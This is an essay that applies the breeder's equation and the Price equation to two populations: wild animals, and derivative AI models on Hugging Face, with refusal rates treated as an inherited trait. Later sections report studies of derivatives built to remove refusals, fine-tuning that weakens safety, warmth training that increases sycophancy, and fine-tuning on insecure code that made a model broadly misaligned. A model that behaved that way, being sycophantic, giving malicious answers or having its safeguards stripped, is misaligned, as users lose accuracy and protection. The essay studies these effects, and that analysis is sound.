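They took genetic constraints seriously as an alternative. A trait may have plenty of additive genetic variance but little that selection can use, because the same genes would disturb other traits. The two traits in the earlier example each had an additive variance of 30 and a genetic covariance of −20. If selection holds trait 2 at its optimum, the variance still available to trait 1 is

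30 − (−20)²/30 ≈ 16.7

With a gradient of 0.05, trait 1 then gains about 0.8 in a generation instead of 1.5. Each additional trait that has to stay the same can reduce the available variance further. Genes may also weaken one another's effects as a trait becomes more extreme, which would reduce the useful variation in whichever direction selection acts.

Fruit flies provide some of the best evidence against this explanation. The genus *Drosophila* is probably at least 50 million years old, and its species live in habitats from rainforest to desert, yet the pattern of veins in their wings has hardly changed. In the laboratory, artificial selection moved arbitrary measures of wing shape by up to 20 standard deviations in relatively few generations. A separate experiment improved flight performance by more than 30 standard deviations and reduced competitive fitness by about 6%, although the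 6% estimate was imprecise. New mutations alone would be enough to produce large changes over geological time. Hansen and Houle estimate that doubling a wing measurement this way would take 150,000 generations. The mutation rate they quote implies closer to 350,000, but either is short compared with 50 million years. They conclude that biologists can neither generally accept nor generally reject constraints as an explanation.

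### The shorter version of the paradox

When stasis lasts decades rather than millions of years, the explanation may be that field biologists have misjudged selection. Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk (2001) noted in *Explaining stasis* that experiments and differences between populations suggest evolution is common in nature, but that remarkably few studies had observed it directly in wild populations. Food can create a misleading S, as it may have done for the stags on Rum, and a worsening environment can hide a genetic gain, as it did in the flycatchers. In both cases, the conflict between selection and genetics is only apparent.

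These explanations don't extend to the longer version. If all the apparent selection were spurious, random drift would still move the average. For a heritability of 0.4 and an effective population size of 1,000, the standard formula predicts that the average would typically move 20 standard deviations in a million generations (the square root of 0.4 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000). Lineages usually change far less than that, so some real force must be limiting the change. A worsening environment could hide a genetic gain for 20 years, but to hide one for a million generations, it would have to keep worsening the whole time.

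Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues (2018), in *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild*, divide the short-term explanations for a missing response into statistical and biological ones. Estimates of additive variance often have wide intervals, and interactions between genes or a shared environment can inflate the estimates. A skewed trait can also produce false evidence of directional selection. The biological explanations include genetic correlations, effects of animals on one another, immigration and selection that changes direction when nobody is measuring it.

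Pujol and colleagues charted the likely effect of each of these mechanisms on the response to selection and on genetic variance, then overlaid the charts to see the combined effect. The charts overlapped most where the response was smaller than the breeder's equation predicts and slightly more genetic variance remained, which is roughly what field studies report. However, this method weights every mechanism equally, and researchers mostly looked for mechanisms that could explain stasis, so the charts are biased towards that result. Pujol and colleagues recommend considering the statistical and biological explanations together, because a biological effect often first appears as a statistical mismatch.

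### Wild populations can evolve

If wild populations lacked usable genetic variation, genetic differences would cause little variation in their fitness. By the same reasoning as for the partridge pea, an additive genetic variance of 0.1 in relative fitness means that selection alone would raise average fitness by 10% in one generation. This figure accounts for trade-offs between traits, because a gene that helps one trait and harms another contributes only through its net effect on fitness.

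Bonnet, Morrissey, de Villemereuil and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, estimated this variance in 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. It differed between populations but was often substantial, and on average was twice as large as previous estimates. This is good evidence against a general shortage of useful variation over a few generations. The Amboseli baboons are a reason for caution, though, because such estimates can be too high. A large genetic variance in fitness also doesn't show which traits are changing, and selection may improve fitness through leg length in one year and through another trait in the next.

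Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, tested whether short-term capacity to evolve is related to long-term change. They measured evolvability as the additive genetic variance divided by the square of the trait's average. This is the proportional change expected in one generation when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. They compared evolvability with the divergence among living populations and species, and among samples in 589 fossil time series. Fossils have no pedigrees, so the researchers estimated their additive genetic variance by multiplying the measured variance by 0.33, the heritability they had estimated from living species.

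Traits with higher evolvability had diverged more. Evolvability explained 30% of the variation in divergence among populations, 12% among species and 37% among fossil samples. The relationship also held for plants and animals raised under common conditions, so environmental effects on the traits cannot fully explain it.

This is surprising, because selection in a constant direction would need only a few dozen generations to produce the typical change between fossil samples thousands of years apart. Even traits with low evolvability should have had time to change as much as the others. Holding overall body size constant reduced the median evolvability by 43%, a drop too small to slow evolution on that scale.

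Holstad and colleagues propose that populations follow an optimum that keeps moving back and forth within limits. The variance of the population average over time is then

D = V·r/(r + a)

V is the variance of the optimum, a is the rate at which the optimum returns to its central value, and r, which is proportional to evolvability, is the rate at which the population follows the optimum. If r equals a, the population's average has half the variance of the optimum. With a tenth of that evolvability, it has only 9%, because the optimum has usually turned back before the population has moved far. Low evolvability can therefore limit change for millions of years, even in a trait that could evolve all the way to the optimum if the optimum stood still.

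The fossil data fit this model well, with estimated half-lives for both rates of between one and about a hundred years. But the fit cannot show which rate is larger, and evolvability matters much less if populations follow the optimum faster than it moves. The model also doesn't explain why evolvability in fly wings is strongly associated with the rate of evolution over millions of years. Where the model applies, evolvability helps predict how widely a trait's average will range, but forecasting any particular generation also requires knowing where the optimum will be.

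## Derivative models on Hugging Face: what is inherited and what users choose

Biologists needed a pedigree, trait measurements and offspring counts to test the breeder's equation on deer and sheep. For AI models, the closest records are on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models with downloadable weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves). *Hugging Face报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the platform held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026.

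A company such as Alibaba or Meta trains and releases a base model, and other people make derivative models from it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and changes the weights. An adapter is a small add-on file that modifies the model when it runs and leaves the original weights unchanged. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A compressed copy stores the same weights less precisely, so the model fits on an ordinary computer.

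An undated Hugging Face table, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 compressed copies. It shows zero merges for every organisation, but people do make merges, so the table evidently misses them.

### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models. Anyone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in the model's metadata. Laufer and colleagues linked derivatives to their named parents to build family trees that start from base models.

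The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children, 5 of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Many other trees are similarly broad and shallow, although a few lines run to nearly 40 generations.

The recorded family trees are shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. Only 40,922 of those children have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 have a great-grandparent, so about 79% of fine-tunes come directly from a model at the top of its recorded tree. Users' choices among base models can affect all of these fine-tunes, but their choices among fine-tunes can pass on a trait only through the remaining fifth.

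### Relatives and the direction of change

Laufer and colleagues treated model metadata as a counterpart of DNA and measured how much two models' labels for licence, language, task and other features overlapped. Models in the same family tree were more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random copying errors would make children resemble their parent more than their siblings. Suppose each child has a 20% chance of changing a label, and siblings never change to the same new label. A child then matches its parent 80% of the time, and two siblings match each other 64% of the time. Siblings can resemble each other more than their parent only if they tend to make the same changes. If 80% of children replace the parent's licence with the same new one and the rest keep it, a child matches its parent 20% of the time, but two siblings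 match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

A shared change from parent to child belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which the breeder's equation leaves out. For these labels the term is large:

| Label | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15% of links, mostly from commercial or restrictive terms to looser ones |
| Language | From many languages to a few, and mostly to English alone |
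| Task | Changes in 23% of links, for example from translation to text generation |
| Description | Shrinks to about half the length; about 30% of derivatives' descriptions contain phrases that mark automatic text |

A single ranking of the 20 most common licences accounts for 84% of licence changes. Some of these changes probably break the parent model's licence terms, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning programs write many descriptions automatically, so models made with the same program look similar.

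These are changes in what uploaders write about their models. A licence can change while the weights stay the same, and fine-tuning can alter how often a model refuses requests without changing any label.

### Missing parents

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin. The share may have changed since, but the records still depend on what uploaders choose to declare. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests claims about where models come from, treats an explicitly declared parent as the most reliable evidence available.

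Missing links bias the data as well as shrinking the sample. A derivative that names no parent looks like a new base model, and its real parent looks less successful than it is. An unringed great tit on Vlieland was almost certainly an immigrant, but a model with no recorded parent may well descend from another model on Hugging Face. If people who remove a model's refusals are also less likely to name the original as the parent, the records will undercount derivatives made this way.

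Even a complete record of parents would leave out some inheritance. Laufer and colleagues treat models of different sizes from the same release as unrelated, although a developer usually trains them on similar data. A model can also inherit behaviour without inheriting weights, when developers train it on another model's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, started with Qwen's weights and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

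Horwitz and colleagues tried to recover family trees from the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so the distance between two models' weights grows with the number of links between them. Fine-tuning also tends to reduce the number of extreme weights, which helps distinguish child from parent. Their method, MoTHer, scores every possible link on both criteria and finds the tree with the best total. On test collections of 105 image models in five trees, it got 83% to 100% of the links right. On a deeper tree of 121 models, it got 79%. The user must specify how many trees there are and whether each model came from general training or fine-tuning.

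Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) gave MoTHer a harder test in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, with 10 base models and 12 children for each. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed links and false ones. F1 was 0.82 when the children were snapshots from a single training run, but between 0 and 0.09 when they differed in their random starting numbers or in a training setting. Accuracy stayed near 99% throughout, but only because almost all pairs of models are unrelated, so a method that found no links would also be right nearly every time. Horwitz and colleagues had seen no such problem with near-identical siblings, but they tested only three. Hugging Face has many near-identical siblings, so the harder test is probably the better guide.

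A newer method tests only whether one particular model is the child of another. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, subtract the child's weights from the parent's and build a third model from the difference. They then check on sample inputs whether the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge it lost add up to the parent's knowledge. They report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models. The test requires both models, and the parent's owner must supply its initial weights and the sample inputs, so the method suits ownership disputes better than a census of 3 million models.

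### How much behaviour passes on

The large surveys of Hugging Face compare labels and count downloads without running the models, so their data cannot be used to estimate the heritability of refusal rate, truthfulness or capability. That would require giving the same test to many parent models and their derivatives.

Falk and colleagues did something close to this with image recognition. They trained seven base models on labelled pictures and three to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned each base model with the same 24 recipes to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Because every parent got the same recipes, skilled developers choosing particular parents could not cause differences between families.

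Among the fine-tunes that reached 65% accuracy, those made from the seven models trained on labelled pictures averaged 78.9%, and those made from the other three averaged 74.8%. The standard deviation within each group was about 5 points, so the difference between the two kinds of parent model accounts for only about a tenth of the variance.

Fine-tuned siblings have a single parent and share everything it passes on, so the variance between families divided by the total variance estimates heritability directly, without the factor of four that half-siblings need. This would put the heritability of accuracy at about 0.1 or more. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation ignores differences between parents of the same kind.

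Inheritance was much stronger in the weights. The average distance between the weights of a parent and its children was 325, compared with 2,753 between different parents. A model can therefore stay close to its parent in weights and still behave quite differently. Recipes strongly influenced accuracy, especially the choice of optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.

The figure of 0.1 does not apply to language models or to refusals. Falk and colleagues chose their recipes to produce diverse models, including some that performed badly. Heritability depends on the range of recipes, just as in animals it depends on the range of environments, and it would be higher if everyone fine-tuned gently.

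The evidence on refusal rate is more indirect. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a derivative of a Mistral model, commissioned by an AI service, that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the requests in a test. Makers who set out to remove refusals can thus nearly eliminate them in one generation, whatever the parent's rate was. By contrast, makers of compressed copies do not retrain the model, so a copy should refuse about as often as its parent, though 10a Labs did not test this.

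If so, heritability is close to 1 for compressed copies, lower for ordinary fine-tunes and close to 0 where the maker deliberately sets the trait. A single estimate for all derivatives would average over these groups and change with their proportions.

### What users choose

Most downloads go to very few models. theCUBE Research, summarising a report that Hugging Face published in August 2026, says 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Only 1.5% of repositories (the pages that each hold a model's files) account for 99.2% of all downloads.

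Such figures vary a lot with the method. If 14.4% of about 3 million models have at least 200 downloads, that is about 430,000 models. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found 851,000 such models a year earlier. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless many models have disappeared from the platform, the two reports must count differently.

Another widely quoted figure seems to be a mistake. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring *State of Open Source* report, attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 for each of 265 weeks. The spring report draws on their study, so 2,875 is probably the correct number.

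Likes measure something different from downloads. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads in 2026 and the top 25 by likes. Likes are concentrated around a model's launch. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, got a record of over 13,000 likes in its first month and had nearly 19,000 in under three months. Interest usually fades quickly, and Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with a model at about six weeks.

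Qwen leads by number of derivatives, however one counts them:

| Count of Qwen derivatives | Number | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| March 2026, with every model that tags Qwen | over 200,000 | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba |
| November 2026 | over 170,000 | Hugging Face |

Constellation Research reported the August figure from Hugging Face, and Alibaba gave its own figure to Fortune (2026). Alibaba may be using a broader definition, like the one that raised the March count. Google came second in August with 82,506 derivatives, and Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama.

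Qwen's lead is recent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 prominent language models and counted new derivatives each month, excluding compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of these new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Lambert and Brand write that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run. There are also more small models, and among the ten most downloaded in each size class the typical gap is only about fourfold. Lambert and Brand also think a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, since many users take the best model available.

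Convenience can be the main reason a model is widely used. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models with reduced refusals. One family of models powers 30% of them, mainly because a popular download service offers it by default.

It is hard to tell whether users choose models for their refusal rate. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs identified hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop. If the models in these repositories get more downloads than average, their size may be the reason, just as food may explain why a stag has both heavy antlers and many calves.

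### Models with reduced refusals

Many people make derivatives that decline fewer requests than the base model. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. New originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the repositories.

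Of the 1,055 makers that 10a Labs found, 61% had released only one model, while 22 accounted for 31% of the originals. Copying is even more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or about nine per original, compared with an average of 2.4.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each but only 7 likes. Downloads were very unevenly distributed. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total, and the typical model probably has far fewer than 15,461.

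### Use and descent

A model can succeed because people run it or because people build on it. Downloads change at once what users meet, even if nobody ever makes a derivative. Only derivatives pass a trait on to later models. Three invented models show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Refusal rate | Downloads | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 16 |
| B | 60% | 3,000 | 3 |
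| C | 10% | 6,000 | 1 |

The unweighted average refusal rate is 53%. Weighted by downloads, it is 33%, the rate the average user encounters. Weighted by derivatives, it is about 82%, the average among parents of the next generation. The selection differential is −20 points if fitness means downloads and +28 points if it means derivatives. Using the download-based differential in the breeder's equation would predict a change in the wrong direction, even if every derivative inherited its parent's refusal rate exactly.

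Among real models, too, use and number of descendants can differ. Lambert and Brand report each family's share of the text generated on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Meta's share of the open models' text fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Llama still had about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27% of the text within about a month of its release, without a matching number of downloads. Compressed copies can also be widely used but rarely have descendants, so Laufer and colleagues left them out when they compared relatives.

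Download counts are a noisy measure even of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so automated software tests can inflate the count by fetching the same small model over and over. Longpre and colleagues found that one popular program routinely downloads OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses, for testing. Downloads can also undercount use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and people can get models from other sites.

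Longpre and colleagues corrected for some of this. They counted one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for many comparisons counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The last rule removes old models that only software still requests, but it also removes old models that people still use.

When someone downloads a compressed copy of a fine-tune, the download could count for the copy, the fine-tune or the base model. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to count downloads for either the downloaded model or its base model, and they use both methods. The choice has large effects because three communities that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. To study what users encounter, the download should count for the copy, because the copy's own refusal rate is the one that affects them.

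Downloads are a worse measure of descent than derivative counts. Developers usually have to download a model before fine-tuning it, but very few downloads lead to a derivative. Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026 and about 113,000 derivatives, or one derivative per 8,300 downloads. Derivative counts are also flawed. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in the counts in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter, and a derivative that nobody uses counts as much as one with a million users.

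### Matching the equation's terms

Each term of the equation has a counterpart that researchers could measure on Hugging Face, at least in principle.

| Term | Counterpart | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trait value, z | Refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests | The large surveys did not measure it, and it depends on which requests the set contains |
| Relative fitness, w | A model's number of derivatives, divided by the average | Many derivatives name no parent, and new models have had little time to gain any |
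| Selection differential, S | Covariance of refusal rate and w | Size, age and convenience affect w and may go with refusal rate |
| Heritability, h² | Slope of derivatives' refusal rates on their parents' | It differs between kinds of derivative, and developers choose their parents |
| Change from parent to offspring, E(wΔz) | Average change in refusal rate from parent to derivative, weighted by w | Some makers change the trait on purpose, so the term may exceed the response to selection |
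| Immigration, M·d | Newly released base models | Releases are few and large, so past ones are a poor guide to the next |
| Generation | One link in a family tree | Links have no fixed length in time, and old models remain available |

The most serious problem that researchers could fix is in estimating heritability. Developers who like a certain fine-tuning recipe may also favour a certain model family. 10a Labs found that one prolific maker of reduced-refusal models took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while another took 83% from Western ones. Siblings on Hugging Face may therefore resemble each other because similar developers fine-tuned them, and an estimate from the existing trees would count that resemblance as inheritance. Repeating the design of Falk and colleagues with language models, using the same recipes for every parent, would separate inheritance from the effect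 of developers' choices.

Such a test would also show what each base model tends to pass on, much as daughters' records do for a dairy bull. With a heritability of 0.1, the average of nine derivatives would estimate this with a reliability of one half. The estimate would hold only for the recipes tested, so they would have to resemble those that developers use.

Population turnover is harder to match, because great tits die and make room for recruits, while a model from 2023 can still become a parent in 2026. If the population included every model ever uploaded, its average refusal rate would barely change from month to month, because more than 3 million old models would outweigh the new ones. A forecaster would do better to define the population as the models that people used or built on in a given month. A model could then leave the population within weeks of its release and return if developers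 took it up again.

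## A worked forecast of how user choice shifts model behaviour

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the breeder's equation to a line of AI models, in an experiment without users. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates pictures from text prompts, on a set of real pictures and had it generate one new picture for each prompt. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion on the new pictures, and continued in this way for six rounds. Every model started from the same weights, so only the pictures passed from one round to the next.

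The pictures began to deteriorate in the third round and were unrecognisable two or three rounds later, whether they were Pokémon drawings, faces, butterflies or handwriting-style illustrations. Replacing 90% of each round's pictures with real ones slowed the decline, but the measured distance from the originals still doubled in six rounds. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, had the largest effect of any setting. At 7.5, a common choice, the pictures filled with harsh detail and repeated patterns, and at 1.0 they blurred. Scales of 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs worked best.

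To explain this, Yoon and colleagues treated the pictures as a population and the amount of fine detail in each as the trait. They modelled a guidance scale of 7.5 as a breeder who keeps the 5% of pictures with the most detail, 2.5 as a milder preference for detail, and 1.0 as a preference for pictures in the lower part of the range. Heritability is again the inherited share of the variance. The inherited variance in each round equals the variance among the pictures selected in the round before, and a constant amount of noise makes up the rest. Under these assumptions the variance settles, and the average ends up moving by the same amount every round:

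change per round = c₁c₂σ_E / √(1 − c₂)

Here c₁ is the selection differential in standard deviations, c₂ is the fraction of the variance left after selection, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the noise. For the top 5%, c₁ is 2.06 and c₂ is 0.13. With a σ_E of 0.25, heritability starts at 0.05 and settles at 0.13, after which the trait's average rises by 0.07 a round. The simulated trait starts at 0.027 and reaches about 0.39 after six rounds.

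Yoon and colleagues report that the simulated averages followed the measured ones closely at all three guidance scales. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they chose the noise level and selection cut-offs to suit the experiment. They also used the standard deviation of the real pictures for the inherited variation alone, although a measured standard deviation normally includes noise. If the trait is raw power, which cannot be negative, a bell curve describes it poorly. With the published settings, the simulated average for low guidance falls below zero in the second round.

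A deeper difficulty is that every picture went into the next training set, and each prompt produced one picture per round. If we pair the pictures by prompt, each has exactly one descendant, so relative fitness is 1 for all of them and its covariance with the trait is zero. The whole change then belongs to the second term of the Price equation, because the guidance scale alters each picture as the model generates it. Selection is a useful analogy here, but no one could measure S, so no one could check the heritability against R/S.

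The model did make one correct prediction that was not obvious. Any lopsided selection should make the average drift indefinitely, so even at the best scale, 2.5, it should drift about 30% as fast as at 7.5. When Yoon and colleagues extended the Pokémon chain to 12 rounds, the pictures made at 2.5 deteriorated too.

A closed chain like this is about as easy to forecast as any case could be. Each round completely replaces the one before, every model has a known parent, the experimenters set the strength of selection and keep it constant, and nothing enters from outside unless they add it. Hugging Face is harder to forecast because thousands of developers choose the parents for their own reasons, old models stay available, and companies keep releasing new base models.

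### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

The Price equation has since worked well in accounting for changes inside a single model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a language model's good answers to make similar answers more likely. The population is all the answers the model might give. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait is a property of the text itself, the second term of the equation is zero, because an answer stays the same when the model changes.

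They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Yet when the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, the models ignored them. The covariances added up to within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model over 20 training steps, and the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

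These are estimates of changes that had already happened. Computing an answer's relative fitness requires the model from after the training step, just as computing a base model's fitness requires a count of the derivatives it eventually had. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation is an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast training. A forecast also needs a rule for how the quantities in the equation will change next, such as the breeder's equation.

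### An invented forecast

All the figures in this example are invented. A forecaster tests the language models that people used last month to make derivatives and finds an average refusal rate of 0.70. Weighted by their number of derivatives, the same models average 0.64, so the selection differential, S, is −0.06. Regressing derivatives' refusal rates on their parents' gives a slope of 0.8, which takes the place of heritability. The breeder's equation then forecasts an average refusal rate of 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.652 for the next generation.

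The table corrects this forecast one step at a time.

| Forecast | Calculation | Average refusal rate | Distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.024 |
| Breeder's equation | 0.70 − 0.048 | 0.652 | 0.072 |
| Only the inherited part of the covariance | 0.70 − 0.01 | 0.690 | 0.034 |
| With the effect of fine-tuning | 0.69 − 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.084 |
| With a new base family | 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.85 | 0.724 | 0 |

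The breeder's equation predicted a fall of almost 5 points, but the average rose by 2.4 points. Allowing for fine-tuning is correct, but doing so without also allowing for the new base family moves the forecast further from the outcome than the uncorrected forecast was. This is because leaving out fine-tuning made the forecast too high, which partly cancelled the other two errors.

### What the choice of parents passes on

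The correction from −0.048 to −0.01 corresponds to the one for the stags on Rum. Suppose that developers mostly choose small models from well-known publishers, and that these publishers ship their small models with permissive default instructions. The defaults lower the refusal rate that a tester measures, but the people who make derivatives replace these instructions. Popular models then have low refusal rates partly because of instructions that their derivatives don't inherit.

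The breeder's equation goes wrong only if popularity is associated differently with the inherited and non-inherited parts of the refusal rate. Developers' motives alone do not cause this error. If a small model refuses little because of its weights, and developers choose it only for its size, its derivatives still start from those weights, and the inherited covariance fully includes that effect.

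Even with a slope of 0.8, a small part of the variance in refusal rates can account for most of their covariance with relative fitness, because the numbers of derivatives vary enormously. If the standard deviation of refusal rates is 0.2, the total variance is 0.04, and only 0.008 of that is not inherited. The slope of relative fitness is −0.01/0.032 = −0.31 on the inherited part and −0.05/0.008 = −6.25 on the rest. The formula from the red deer section, V_A(1 − h²)(β_E − β_A), gives an error of 0.032 × 0.2 × (−5.94) = −0.038, which is the gap between −0.048 and −0.01.

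### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning changes refusal rates whichever parent models people choose, so its effect belongs to the second term of the Price equation. This can happen even when nobody intends to remove refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two models, although less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

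The size of the shift varies a lot. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public fine-tunes from Hugging Face with the instruction-tuned model each lineage is based on, using the same prompts and judges. On their safety score, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests, the Llama-3.2-1B group averaged 4.9 points below the reference model. That is close to the invented 0.05, but the group includes the raw model from which Meta made the instruction-tuned one. Without that ancestor, the average loss is 3.1 points. The remaining seven models range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2, with a median loss of 2.0. The average safety score of the Qwen derivatives did not fall.

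Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages do not describe a typical derivative. No single figure is likely to fit all derivatives either. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models lost more of their safety when their original safety training data resembled the data later used for fine-tuning, with harmfulness scores differing by up to 10 percentage points. A forecaster would therefore need to know what people are fine-tuning for, which can change from month to month.

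### A new base family

New base models act as immigrants in this population. In the notation of the Vlieland section, M is 0.4, d is 0.85 − 0.64 = 0.21 and M·d is 0.084, which is larger than the other two changes combined. The average would have stayed at 0.70 if the new family had taken 29% of the next generation, and would have risen with any larger share. Such a share is plausible, since Lambert and Brand saw Qwen's share of new derivatives rise from 1% to 69% in about two years.

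The gap between families can also be large. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. On one of their four benchmarks, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful prompts and a DeepSeek model of similar size to 29.7%. Refusal behaviour tended to vary less within a family than between families, even across several generations of models. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers), because few families had several generations to compare.

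The result depends on whether 0.85 is the average for the new family's derivatives, as the table assumes, or the rate of the base models as released. If it is the base models' rate, and fine-tuning lowers it by 0.05 as it does elsewhere, the derivatives average 0.80, the overall average is 0.704, and the predicted rise almost disappears. Testing the new base model on its release day therefore doesn't measure the derivatives' average, which the forecast uses.

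### Behaviours that change together

Even a perfect forecast of refusals could miss changes in other traits, as forecasts of Holstein milk yield missed changes in fertility. Several experiments show that training a model for one trait can alter others.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to give warmer, more empathetic answers. They rewrote the answers in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained the models on these conversations. The warm models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user mentioned a false belief. To check that fine-tuning itself was not the cause, they also trained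 three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but one did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. If a quarter of users switched from the original models to the warm ones, the average error rate across users' conversations would rise by about 1.9 percentage points, while the average refusal rate would hardly change.

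A harmful change can leave refusals intact too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The fine-tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests complied more but did not become broadly misaligned. The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so even a description of the training data may not be enough to predict the side effects.

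These experiments show what happens when a developer changes a model. The correlated response to users' choices depends instead on the covariance between inherited behaviours across the models on offer. Training can link two behaviours that vary independently among existing models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often their 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. If that holds generally, users who abandon models for refusing too much will not favour models that answer harmful requests. But with only 21 models, the data are consistent with any correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41, and the measured correlation reflects non-inherited differences as well as inherited ones.

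### Changing tastes and interacting models

The forecast also assumes that this month's S helps predict next month's. That assumption failed for the anoles in Florida because the direction of selection kept changing. With AI models, S may also change because people come to like what the models give them.

Wei, Xie and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). In each round, users see several outputs and tend to pick the one closest to their tastes, and developers train the next version of the model on the picked outputs. Users' tastes then shift towards the new version's average output. If the developers use no other data, any output with a large enough early lead eventually takes over completely. If they add enough data from a fixed outside source, the system settles on the same mixture of outputs wherever it started.

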